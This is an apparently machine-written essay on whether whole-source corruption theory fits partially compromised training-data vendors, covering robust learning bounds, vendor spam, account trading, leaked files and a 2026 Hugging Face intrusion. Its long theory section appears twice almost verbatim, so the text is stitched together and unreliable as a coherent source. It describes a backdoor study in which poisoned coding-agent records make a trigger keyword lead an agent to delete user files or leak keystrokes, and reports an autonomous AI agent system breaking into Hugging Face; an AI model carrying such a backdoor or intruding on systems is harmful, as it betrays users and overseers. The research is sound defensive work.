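# Whether whole-source corruption assumptions fit partially compromised data vendors

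## The whole-source corruption model and what it guarantees

Whole-source corruption assumes that an adversary fully controls some of the suppliers of a training set and that the rest are honest. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) gave the assumption its standard statistical form. Its motivating case was a phone keyboard that learns from the typing of millions of users, a few of whom try to sabotage it. A company that buys training data from vendors faces a similar problem. It cannot check every item, so it has to decide how far to rely on each vendor.

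A buyer gets data from m sources. A source is a supplier, such as a data vendor, whose items reach the buyer under one label (some papers write "batch", "party" or "worker"). An item is one training example, document or annotation. Each source delivers n items, so the buyer holds mn items. Under whole-source corruption, an adversary controls at most a fraction ε of the sources. It can look at the honest data before writing every item in its sources, and it can coordinate them. All other sources draw their items independently from the target distribution, the one the buyer wants to learn about.

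An older assumption, item-level contamination, limits only the fraction of bad items in the pooled data, regardless of which sources they came from. An adversary who controls εm sources also controls a fraction ε of the pooled items, so whole-source corruption is a special case of item-level contamination at the same ε. The reverse is not true, because under item-level contamination the adversary may spread its εmn items across all m sources. Whole-source corruption rules this out, and everything the buyer gains comes from that restriction.

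Total variation distance and excess risk measure the gain. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the buyer's estimate is within 0.01 of the target in total variation, the frequency it gives for any property of a document, such as being in French or containing code, is off by at most one percentage point. Average risk is the expected loss of a prediction rule on a fresh item from the target distribution. For a classifier that loses one point per mistake, this is the error rate. Excess risk is the difference between a rule's average risk and that of the best available rule.

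### Estimating frequencies

Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give a simple example of what an adversary can do at the item level, adapted here to a data buyer. In one possible world, no document in the target distribution contains medical advice. In another, a fraction ε of them do. An adversary who may rewrite any fraction ε of the pool can add medical advice to that share of the first world's documents, which makes the pool look exactly like the second world's. The buyer sees the same data in both worlds, so its estimate of the fraction containing medical advice must be off by at least ε/2 in one of them. This is an error floor, meaning error that remains however much data the buyer collects.

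Source labels make it possible to tell the two worlds apart. With 100 sources of 10,000 documents each and ε = 0.1, every honest source in the second world would contain about 1,000 documents with medical advice. In the first world, 90 sources contain none, and the adversary cannot add any to them because it controls only the other ten.

The adversary can still get away with something subtler, and Qiao and Valiant worked out how much. When all honest sources share the target distribution, the buyer can estimate it to within a total variation distance of order ε/√n. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. (Their theorem lets honest sources deviate a little from the target, by a source slack η, at the price of an extra error of order η. Here η = 0.)

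The √n comes from repeated draws. Suppose half of the documents in the target distribution have some property. A single document gives almost no evidence of whether the true share is 0.50 or 0.51. But an honest source of 10,000 documents will contain about 5,000 with the property, with a standard deviation of 50, and a true share of 0.51 would raise the expected count by 100, or two standard deviations. In general, a shift of size δ in the distribution of one item becomes a shift of order δ√n in the distribution of a whole source's delivery, as long as δ is small compared with 1/√n.

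An adversary with a fraction ε of the sources can change the observed distribution of deliveries by at most ε. It can therefore make one target look like another only if δ√n is at most about ε, or equivalently if δ is at most about ε/√n. For the lower bound, Qiao and Valiant took two coins whose biases differ by ε/√(2n), showed that the deliveries from the two differ by at most ε, and constructed adversarial deliveries that make the two mixtures identical.

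Considering what an adversary can do leads to the same number. A bad source that reports a share of 0.9 when most others report about 0.5 stands out, and the buyer can drop it. To blend in, the source has to stay within about 1/√n of the truth, or 0.01 in the example. If ten sources out of a hundred each shift their share by 0.01, the overall average moves by 0.001. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm builds on this observation. For a given event, it compares each source's frequency with the median over all sources and penalizes any source that differs from the median by more than chance would explain. It then deletes sources at random, with probability proportional to the penalty, until the total penalty is low. Each deletion removes an adversarial source with probability at least 0.95.

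For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the error is of order ε/√n = 0.1/100 = 0.001. If the adversary could corrupt the same share of items anywhere, the error would be about 0.1, larger by a factor of √n. This difference disappears when each source delivers a single item (n = 1). Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that the problem is then the ordinary item-level one, and an error of order ε is unavoidable.

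These figures leave out large constants. Qiao and Valiant proved their upper bound only for ε below 1/900, and the running time of their main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of distinct values an item can take. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm runs in polynomial time and covers ε up to 0.4, but its error bound has an extra factor of √(log(1/ε)). Their theorem bounds twice the total variation distance, with a constant of 100. With the numbers above, it guarantees a total variation distance of at most about 0.076, which is worse than the item-level floor of 0.05. Each source would need more than about 23,000 items for the proved bound to drop below that floor. The true constant is probably much smaller, since in their simulations the algorithm did nearly as well as an oracle that knew which sources were adversarial. Still, for a buyer with 10,000 items per vendor, 0.001 indicates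 the rough scale of the error and is not a guarantee.

### Learning a prediction rule

Most buyers want a trained model rather than a table of frequencies. The standard theory of learning such models is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of hypotheses (candidate prediction rules) is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, can make the excess risk as small as desired with probability as close to 1 as desired.

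Contamination of a single dataset destroys this property. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* analyses a model in which the adversary gets to replace each item with probability α. It proves that no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1−α), whatever its computing power and however many items it sees. The proof again uses two worlds. Two rules agree on the common examples but disagree on two rare ones, u and w. The first rule makes u positive and w negative, and the second does the reverse. In each world, the truly positive rare example makes up a share e of the honest positive examples, and the adversary inserts the other one with a false positive label. The learner then sees the true positive with frequency (1−α)e and the false one with frequency α. When e = α/(1−α), these frequencies are equal, and the positive examples look the same in both worlds. The same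 construction works for the negative examples, so the learner can only guess which rule is correct.

At α = 0.1 this floor is about 0.11. It rises to 2α, or 0.2, in the model from *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), where the adversary inspects the whole dataset before choosing which items to corrupt. Both figures apply to deterministic prediction rules. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that randomised rules can do somewhat better, but the achievable error stays proportional to α.

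Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that the floor disappears when the bad items fill whole sources and fewer than half of the sources are bad. Their theorem covers every hypothesis class with uniform convergence, which means that with enough honest data, the average loss on the data approaches the average risk for all hypotheses at once. For these classes, the excess risk goes to zero as n grows, even if m stays fixed.

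The proof is constructive. It filters the sources and then trains in the ordinary way:

1. For every pair of sources, compute the discrepancy: the largest difference, over all hypotheses considered, between the average losses on the two datasets.
2. Set a threshold equal to the sum of the two sources' sampling errors. The sampling error is how far the average loss on n honest items can plausibly stray from the average risk, and it is typically of order 1/√n.
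3. Trust a source if its discrepancy to at least half of the others is below the threshold.
4. Pool the trusted sources and choose the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on them.

With high probability, all honest sources lie within the threshold of one another. They form a majority, so they all pass. Some adversarial sources may pass too, but only if they are close to at least half of the others. At least one of those neighbours must be honest, because the adversary has too few sources to supply them all. For every hypothesis, the average loss on such a source is then within three sampling errors of the true average risk. Adversarial sources make up at most a fraction ε of what the filter keeps, so together they can shift the average loss by no more than 3ε sampling errors. The filter therefore removes vendors that would do much damage, but it keeps bad vendors that have changed too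 little to matter.

The resulting excess risk is of order

1/√((1−ε)mn) + ε/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest items, and the second is the price of the adversary. In the running example there are 900,000 honest items, so each term is about 0.001. A single honest vendor with 10,000 items would give 0.01. An honest party therefore gains by joining the pool even though a tenth of the other participants are hostile. The filter also works without knowing ε, and if every source turns out to be honest, the rate falls back to the standard 1/√(mn).

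These guarantees require an honest majority. If half of the sources collude on one consistent false distribution, the buyer cannot tell from the data which half is honest. Qiao and Valiant make the same point about estimating frequencies. A buyer who already has some trusted data can use it to choose between the two halves, but that is an additional assumption.

The theorem's guarantee depends on when the adversary picks its vendors. The rate above assumes that the set of bad sources is fixed independently of the data, as when hackers have broken into certain companies. Konstantinov and colleagues also consider an adversary who sees all the deliveries before choosing which sources to take over. Against that adversary, their second term becomes the fourth root of ε, divided by √n, or about 0.006 in the example. They suspect that the fourth root comes from their proof technique rather than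 the problem itself.

Computation is the other limitation. Step 1 requires a maximum over every hypothesis in the class, and Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately leave aside how much computation this takes. For a large neural network, nobody can compute it exactly. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) achieves an excess risk of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n) for any class of finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce), with ε up to 0.4 and enough sources. Its general method is not computationally efficient either, though the paper gives an efficient classifier for rules made of intervals on a line. For realistic models, the theorems establish that source labels carry enough information to defeat the adversary, but they don't provide a practical way to use it.

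### What merging destroys, and what more vendors cannot fix

A buyer's simplest option is to pool all deliveries and train on them, perhaps with a robust procedure that looks for bad items. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the buyer then loses the guarantee, even though the adversary is no stronger than before and still corrupts only its own sources.

The proof uses two kinds of item, one common and one rare, and two hypotheses that disagree about the rare item's label. The rare item has probability ε/(2(1−ε)), or about 0.056 in the running example, so the ninety honest vendors deliver roughly 50,000 copies of it, all correctly labelled. The adversary's ten vendors hold 100,000 items in total. The adversary makes 50,000 of these copies of the rare item with the wrong label, and the rest correctly labelled common items. The pool then contains equal numbers of both versions of the rare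 item and would look the same if the true label were the opposite one, so no procedure that uses only the pool can do better than guess that label. Against such an adversary, a merged learner has, with probability above 1/20, an average risk above ε/(8(1−ε)), even though a perfect rule exists. This bound is about 0.014 here, and increasing n does not reduce it.

When the data keeps its source labels, the same attack is easy to detect. Each honest vendor has about 556 correctly labelled copies of the rare item, while the bad vendors have an average of 5,000 wrongly labelled copies each, half of what they deliver. A hypothesis that classifies the rare item correctly has zero loss on every honest source and a loss of about 0.5 on the bad ones. With enough items per source, that gap exceeds any threshold the filter would set. *The poison of dimensionality* describes the general practice as source-based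 learning, which keeps each source's data separate and combines the sources by a robust rule.

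## The whole-source corruption model and what it guarantees

Whole-source corruption is the assumption that an adversary fully controls some suppliers of training data and that the rest are honest. Qiao and Valiant (2017) gave the assumption its standard statistical form in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*. Their motivating case was a phone keyboard that learns from the typing of millions of users, a few of whom try to sabotage it. A company that buys training data from vendors faces a similar problem, because it cannot check every item and has to decide how far to rely on each vendor.

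A buyer receives n items from each of m sources. A source is a supplier whose items reach the buyer under one label, such as a data vendor (some papers write "batch", "party" or "worker"). An item is one training example, document or annotation. Under whole-source corruption, an adversary controls at most a fraction ε of the sources. It may look at the honest data before writing every item in its sources, and it may coordinate them. All other sources draw their items independently from the target distribution, which the buyer wants to learn about.

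An older assumption, item-level contamination, limits only the fraction of bad items in the pooled data, regardless of source. An adversary who controls εm sources also controls a fraction ε of the pooled items, so whole-source corruption is a special case of item-level contamination at the same ε. The reverse does not hold, because item-level contamination also lets the adversary scatter its εmn items over all m sources, a few in each. Everything the buyer gains by assuming whole-source corruption instead comes from ruling out this scattering.

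The gain can be measured in total variation distance or in risk. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the buyer's estimate is within 0.01 of the target in total variation, then its estimate of how often any property occurs, such as a document being in French or containing code, is off by at most one percentage point. Average risk is the expected loss of a prediction rule on a new item from the target distribution. For a classifier that loses one point per mistake, this is the error rate. Excess risk is the difference between a rule's average risk and that of the best rule available.

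### Estimating frequencies

*Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a simple example of what an adversary can do at the item level, adapted here to the buyer. In one possible world, no document in the target distribution contains medical advice. In another, a fraction ε of them do. An adversary who may rewrite any fraction ε of the pool can add medical advice to its share of the documents in the first world, which makes the pool look like the second world's, and change nothing in the second. The buyer sees the same data either way, so its estimate of the fraction containing medical advice must be wrong by at least ε/2 in one of the two worlds. This is an error floor, meaning error that remains however much data the buyer collects.

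Source labels make the two worlds distinguishable. With 100 sources of 10,000 documents each and ε = 0.1, every honest source in the second world would contain about 1,000 documents with medical advice. In the first world, the 90 honest sources contain none, and the adversary cannot add any to them because it controls only the other ten.

The adversary can still get away with something subtler, and Qiao and Valiant worked out how much. When all honest sources share the target distribution, the buyer can estimate it to within a total variation distance of order ε/√n. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even with infinitely many sources. (Their theorem lets honest sources deviate a little from the target, by a source slack η, at the price of an extra error of order η. Here η = 0.)

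The √n comes from repeated draws. Suppose half of the documents in the target distribution have some property. A single document gives almost no evidence about whether the true share is 0.50 or 0.51. But an honest source of 10,000 documents will contain about 5,000 with the property, with a standard deviation of 50, and a true share of 0.51 would raise the expected count by 100, or two standard deviations. In general, a shift of size δ in the distribution of one item becomes a shift of order δ√n in the distribution of a source's whole delivery, as long as δ is small compared with 1/√n.

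An adversary with a fraction ε of the sources can change the observed distribution of deliveries by at most ε. It can therefore make one target look like another only if δ√n is at most about ε, so δ is at most about ε/√n. For the lower bound, Qiao and Valiant took two coins whose biases differ by ε/√(2n), showed that the distributions of their deliveries differ by at most ε, and constructed adversarial deliveries that make the two mixtures identical.

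The same number follows from the limits on what an adversary can do undetected. If most sources report a share of about 0.5, the buyer can spot and drop a bad source that reports 0.9. To blend in, the source has to stay within about 1/√n of the true share, or 0.01 in the example. If ten sources out of a hundred each shift their share by 0.01, the overall average moves by 0.001. Jain and Orlitsky built their algorithm on this observation. For a given event, it compares each source's frequency with the median over all sources and penalizes any source that differs from the median by more than chance would explain. It then deletes sources at random, with probability proportional to their penalties, until the total penalty is low. Each deleted source is adversarial with probability at least 0.95.

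For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the error is of order 0.1/100 = 0.001, compared with about 0.1 if the adversary could corrupt the same share of items anywhere. This √n advantage disappears when each source delivers a single item. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that the problem is then the ordinary item-level one and that an error of order ε is unavoidable.

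These figures leave out large constants. Qiao and Valiant proved their upper bound only for ε below 1/900, and the running time of their main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of distinct values an item can take. Jain and Orlitsky's algorithm runs in polynomial time and covers ε up to 0.4, but its error bound has an extra factor of √(log(1/ε)). The constant in their theorem is 100, for a distance that is twice the total variation. With the numbers above, the theorem guarantees a total variation distance of about 0.076, which is worse than the item-level floor of 0.05. Each source would need more than about 23,000 items for the proved bound to drop below that floor. The true constant is probably much smaller, since in their simulations the algorithm did nearly as well as an oracle that knew which sources were adversarial. Even so, a buyer with 10,000 items per vendor should treat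 0.001 as the rough scale of the error, since the proved bound is much larger.

### Learning a prediction rule

Most buyers want a trained model rather than a table of frequencies. The standard theory for this is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. A class of hypotheses (candidate prediction rules) is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, can make the excess risk arbitrarily small with probability arbitrarily close to one.

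This property no longer holds when a single dataset is contaminated. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* analyses a model in which an adversary can replace each item with probability α. It proves that no learner can guarantee an error below α/(1−α), however much computing power or data it has. The proof again uses two worlds, each with a different true rule. The rules agree on the common examples but disagree on two rare ones, u and w. The first rule makes u positive and w negative, and the second does the reverse. In each world, the rare example that really is positive makes up a share e of the honest positive examples, and the adversary inserts the other as a false positive. The learner then sees the true positive with frequency (1−α)e and the false one with frequency α. These frequencies are equal when e = α/(1−α), so the positive examples look the same in both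 worlds. The same construction works for the negative examples, so the learner can only guess which rule is true.

At α = 0.1 this floor is about 0.11. It rises to 2α, or 0.2, in the model from *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002), where the adversary inspects the whole dataset before choosing which items to corrupt. Both figures apply to deterministic prediction rules. Randomised rules can do somewhat better, but the achievable error stays proportional to α (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*).

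Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that the floor disappears when the bad items fill whole sources and fewer than half of the sources are bad. For every class with uniform convergence, the excess risk then goes to zero as n grows, even if m stays fixed. Uniform convergence means that with enough honest data, the average loss on the data approaches the average risk for all hypotheses at once.

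The proof is constructive. It filters the sources and then trains in the ordinary way:

1. For every pair of sources, compute the discrepancy: the largest difference, over all hypotheses considered, between the average losses on the two datasets.
2. Set a threshold equal to the sum of the two sources' sampling errors. The sampling error is how far the average loss on n honest items can plausibly stray from the average risk, and it is typically of order 1/√n.
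3. Trust a source if its discrepancy to at least half of the others is below the threshold.
4. Pool the trusted sources and choose the hypothesis with the lowest average loss on them.

Honest sources form a majority and, with high probability, all lie within the threshold of one another, so they all pass the filter. An adversarial source may also pass, but only if it is close to at least half of the other sources. At least one of those must be honest, because the adversary controls too few sources to supply them all. For every hypothesis, the average loss on the adversarial source is therefore within three sampling errors of the true average risk. Adversarial sources make up at most a fraction ε of what the filter keeps, so they can shift the average loss by no more than 3ε sampling errors. The filter thus removes vendors whose data would do much damage, but it can keep bad vendors whose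 data has changed too little to matter.

The resulting excess risk is of order

1/√((1−ε)mn) + ε/√n,

up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest items, and the second is the price of the adversary. In the running example there are 900,000 honest items, so each term is about 0.001. A single honest vendor with 10,000 items would give 0.01. An honest party therefore gains by joining the pool even though a tenth of the participants are hostile. The filter also works without knowing ε, and if every source turns out to be honest, the rate falls back to the standard 1/√(mn).

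These guarantees require an honest majority of sources. If half of the sources collude on one consistent false distribution, the buyer sees two groups of equal size and cannot tell from the data which is honest. Qiao and Valiant make the same point about estimating frequencies. A buyer who has some data it already trusts can use it to identify the honest group, but having such data is an additional assumption.

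The rate above assumes that the choice of bad sources does not depend on the data, as when hackers have broken into certain companies. Konstantinov and colleagues also treat an adversary who sees all the deliveries before choosing which sources to take over. Their guarantee is weaker against this adversary, because the second term becomes the fourth root of ε divided by √n, or about 0.006 in the example. They suspect that the fourth root comes from their proof technique and not from the problem itself.

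The other weakness is computational. Step 1 requires a maximum over every hypothesis in the class, and Konstantinov and colleagues deliberately set aside how much computation this takes. For a large neural network, nobody can compute it exactly. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) achieves an excess risk of order ε√(log(1/ε)/n) for any class of finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings the class can produce), with ε up to 0.4 and enough sources. But its general method is also computationally inefficient, and the efficient classifier it provides is for rules made of intervals on a line. For realistic models, the theorems show that source labels carry enough information to defeat the adversary, but they don't provide a practical way to use it.

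### What merging destroys, and what more vendors cannot fix

The simplest approach for a buyer is to pool all deliveries and train on them, perhaps with a robust procedure that looks for bad items. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that the guarantee no longer holds under this approach, even though the adversary is no stronger than before and still alters data only from its own sources.

The proof uses two kinds of item, one common and one rare, and two hypotheses that disagree about the rare item's label. The rare item has probability ε/(2(1−ε)), or about 0.056 in the running example, so the ninety honest vendors deliver roughly 50,000 correctly labelled copies of it. The adversary controls the other ten vendors' 100,000 items. It replaces them with 50,000 copies of the rare item with the wrong label and fills the rest with correctly labelled common items. The pool now contains equal numbers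 of both versions and would look the same if the true label were the opposite one, so no procedure that uses only the pool can do better than guess the rare item's label. Against such an adversary, a merged learner's average risk exceeds ε/(8(1−ε)), about 0.014 here, with probability above 1/20, even though a perfect rule exists. A larger n does not reduce this bound.

The same attack is easy to detect when each item is still tagged with its vendor. Each honest vendor has about 556 correctly labelled copies of the rare item, while the bad vendors have on average 5,000 wrongly labelled copies, half their data. A hypothesis that gets the rare item right has zero loss on every honest source and a loss of about 0.5 on the bad ones, and sampling error in 10,000 items is far too small to explain that gap. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) describes the general practice as source-based learning,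 which keeps each source's data separate and combines the sources by a robust rule.

Adding vendors also helps only up to a point. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that, against a suitable adversary, every multi-source learner has an average risk above ε/(8n) with probability above 1/20, however large the number of vendors m is. This time the rare item has probability ε/(2n), so most vendors never deliver it. In the example, about five vendors in a hundred would have it. The adversary copies the deliveries of the honest vendors that have the item, flips the item's label in the copies, and submits them as its own. The buyer might see four vendors who label the item one way, four otherwise identical vendors who label it the other way, and ninety-two who do not have it. With ten times as many vendors, both groups would be ten times as large, and the buyer still could not tell which was honest.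 More items per vendor do help, because more honest vendors then have the rare item, and eventually the adversary has too few sources to match them.

In the example this bound is about one in a million, which is negligible. It is also far below ε/√n, so for prediction rules the exact error an adversary can add is still unknown, but lies between the two. Qiao and Valiant settled the question for frequencies. The dependence on n still matters in practice because, for a given ε, a few large deliveries protect the buyer better than many small ones. If the buyer gets the same million items from 10,000 vendors with 100 items each, and a tenth of the vendors are again bad, the adversary's term ε/√n rises from 0.001 to 0.01.

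### What the buyer has assumed

All of these results require the buyer to know which items came from which source. *Defense via Consensus* (2026), which proposes a defence for adapting a model to data from several sources, formally assumes this and ties the assumption to data from contracted vendors or licensed providers. A buyer of such data can easily meet the condition because its records show who delivered what.

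Besides a record of deliveries, the theorems require vendor labels to mark the boundaries of corruption. The guarantees cover a vendor with any fraction α of bad items, provided the buyer's ε is large enough to include that vendor, because an adversary who may alter every item may also alter only some. Every vendor not counted as corrupted must be clean in all n items. A vendor with one planted item among 10,000 therefore counts as much toward ε as a vendor that fabricated its whole delivery, and once half of the vendors have one such item each, the theorems give no guarantee.

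## How real data vendors come to deliver bad items

Whether it makes sense to count a vendor with one planted item as fully corrupted depends on how bad items get into a delivery. A data vendor consists of many people and computer systems, most with access to only part of what the vendor sells. The fraction α of bad items therefore depends on which of them are dishonest, careless or hacked.

### From recruitment to delivery

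Scale AI, a well-documented example, sells annotated training data to AI developers. In 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of the company. Independent contractors do much of the work through platforms Scale AI owns, including Outlier and Remotasks.

*Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes how a contractor joins such a platform. The applicant submits a name, address and phone number, confirms the number, provides identity and tax documents, and sets up payment. The companies automate this process because they want to grow their workforce quickly. Anyone who completes it can write items, but only as many as one account handles. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 accounts each write 50 of a vendor's 10,000 items. One dishonest worker then writes at most 50 bad items, so α is at most 0.005.

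The vendor next assigns accounts to projects, often by subject. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 items are chemistry problems and that 20 accounts write them. Someone who controls ten of those accounts can write 500 bad items, which is only 5 percent of the delivery but half of the chemistry problems.

An account holder may not be the person who does the work. Some account owners in Europe and North America pass their tasks to a "tasker" in a poorer country and split the pay. The vendor's records then show a verified name next to items that somebody else wrote.

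Reviewers approve or reject finished work. A careful reviewer lowers α by rejecting bad items, but a dishonest one can approve them from every account in the queue and, where the software allows edits, add more. If each reviewer handles 20 accounts, one dishonest reviewer can affect up to 1,000 items, for an α of up to 0.1.

Finally, the vendor assembles the approved items and sends them to the buyer. Anyone with write access to the storage can change any item at this point, after the last human check. An owner who wants to corrupt the data can do so at every stage, up to α = 1.

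### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises a 2025 report by the magazine Inc. on Bulba Experts, a Scale AI project for Google that was supposed to employ specialists in the relevant fields. Inc. drew on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. For 11 months between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with what the documents call spam: gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT models. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved work, told Inc. that nobody checked backgrounds or verified degrees. The manager also said that Scale AI's allocation team once put 800 spammers into the manager's team, where they spammed all of the tasks.

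Scale AI tried to stop this. Its memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Kenya and Venezuela, and it advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT's writing. Some contributors it caught came back through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location.

Scale AI disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that the Inc. article was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards for detecting and removing spam before anything went to customers. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a commentary that quotes the Inc. article, reproduces his reply. Inc. only raised the question of whether the episode had muddied Google's data.

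Osborne accepts in the reply that there was spam to remove, so the disagreement is about how much of it got past review. The former queue manager said there were too few people to track the spammers down. Neither account gives a count of spam items in the data Google received. A large fraction of the submitted items could have been bad even if almost none of the delivered items were.

The spammers wanted to be paid, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they were trying to change how Google's models behave. Gibberish on many subjects mostly wastes training data, so each item does less harm than one from an attacker, who would write plausible items that all push the model in one direction. But the same weak vetting would have let an attacker in, and plausible items would have been harder to spot than gibberish.

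Managers can also lower the quality of a whole programme. casilli.fr's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* recounts a year-long investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while people on minimal pay did the work. Such a staffing decision affects far more items than any one contractor could write, though it isn't sabotage either.

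### Accounts for sale

One person can do more damage with many accounts than with one, and accounts are traded. AlgorithmWatch found people trading accounts for Outlier and similar companies, such as CrowdGen and Prolific, in Facebook and WhatsApp groups. Its reporters invented a Spanish resident, "Bartolome". A man with a Kenyan phone number who called himself Felix offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name, and said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. Felix used a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a VPN. Outlier's system texted Bartolome's phone and then asked for photo ID, at which point the reporters broke off contact.

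In a second experiment, the reporters advertised for taskers and offered them 40 percent of an account's earnings. A respondent called Mugo claimed to manage a team that could work on maths, physics, chemistry and generative AI accounts. He complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

The reporters asked Outlier whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Its spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company monitors behaviour, investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Mugo's complaint suggests that these checks catch some of the trade.

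The sellers' figures may be unreliable. Another seller took $100 from the reporters for an account, demanded $50 more and never handed it over. The people renting accounts wanted to earn western wages, and one of them told the reporters that poor work gets accounts suspended, which gives a tasker a reason to work carefully. AlgorithmWatch did not report any poisoned items.

Still, its findings mean that far fewer than 200 independent people may be running a vendor's 200 verified accounts. This weakens a quality check in which the vendor gives the same item to several accounts and keeps the majority answer. If one person runs most of those accounts, the majority answer is whatever that person wrote. Konstantinov and colleagues' source filter fails for the same reason when most sources are hostile.

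### Exposed files and intruders

In June 2025, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) described a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale AI kept instructions, training data and other material for major clients in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 such documents, and outsiders could edit some of the files. An attacker who could edit an instruction manual could corrupt data without writing a single item, because honest annotators who followed the altered rule would produce bad items throughout a task type. Ticong gives no case of anyone tampering with the files. Scale AI said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

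In July 2026, an intruder broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models that developers download, much as a vendor's delivery system does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. The intruder was an autonomous AI agent system, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that its own models were involved. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the attack began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. The dataset attacked the software that processed it, which is different from poisoning a model that trains on it.

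Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cautions that such findings cover only what the company examined, and that finding no unauthorised package does not prove the intruder lacked write access. After learning of a breach, a vendor's customers might likewise never find out which items the intruder could have changed. Intruders can also enter through software that several vendors share, as in the breach of the data vendor Mercor through the LiteLLM library.

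### A laboratory test of poisoned training data

No buyer in these cases is known to have trained on a delivery that was deliberately poisoned. The evidence about what such poison could do comes from laboratories. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post from November, that poisoned datasets and model files can lead to malicious actions such as running an attacker's code on a user's machine. The post covers post-training, the stage after initial training in which developers teach a model particular skills.

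Three of the same researchers took part in an experiment on this danger. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, fine-tuned two small open models on records of a coding agent solving tasks. They altered some of the records to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attack works as follows:

1. A keyword appears in something the agent reads while working, such as the result of a file search.
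2. The agent notes the keyword in its written reasoning.
3. It issues the attacker's command, for example to delete the user's files or to leak every command the user types.

For each altered record, the researchers also included a version without the keyword or the command, so the model would learn to react to the keyword alone.

The amount of poison made a large difference. Syros and colleagues state their poison rates relative to the clean records. If the extra unaltered versions are also counted, their rates of 10, 25 and 50 percent correspond to about 8, 17 and 25 percent of the whole training set. At 8 percent or less, which they tested only with the command that leaks what the user types, the backdoor never worked in code repositories unlike the training tasks. At 17 percent it worked there in 33 to 63 percent of trials, depending on the model and the command, and at 25 percent in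 84 to 95 percent. On tasks similar to the training data, 17 percent was enough for it to work in at least 86 percent of trials.

When the researchers removed the reasoning about the keyword and the command from the poisoned records, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1 percent or less. Planting the backdoor also made the models worse at ordinary coding. A short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks correctly, recovered much of the lost performance but left the backdoor almost unchanged, so a buyer can't count on later training to remove it.

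The attacker studied by Syros and colleagues has more power than a data vendor. It controls the entire training set and the training method, including which parts of each record the model learns from. In their scenario the victim downloads the finished model, whereas a data buyer does the training itself.

The percentages still give a sense of scale. If a buyer fine-tuned a coding agent on one vendor's records alone, a hostile owner could easily poison 17 percent of them, but a worker who wrote 0.5 percent of the records would fall far below the level at which this attack worked. If the buyer pooled records from 100 equally large vendors, reaching 17 percent would require poisoning every record from 17 of them. These thresholds may not apply to other attacks. In pretraining experiments, about 250 poisoned documents planted a simpler backdoor in models of several sizes.

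### What each route can corrupt

The table uses the illustrative vendor with 10,000 items and 200 accounts. Its figures show the most each culprit could corrupt.

| Route | Corruption pattern | Items within reach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rogue worker | A few items | 50 (α = 0.005) | Landymore describes spam written for pay. Scale AI says it removed spam before delivery. |
| A group of accounts | Many items of one task type | 500 of 1,000 chemistry items (α = 0.05) | AlgorithmWatch documents a trade in accounts, with no known poisoning. |
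| An intruder in the delivery system | Any items the intruder picks | Up to 10,000 (α up to 1) | Hugging Face reports access to internal datasets and no sign of tampering with public ones. |
| A hostile owner | All items | 10,000 (α = 1) | Syros and colleagues show the effect of a fully controlled training set in a laboratory. |

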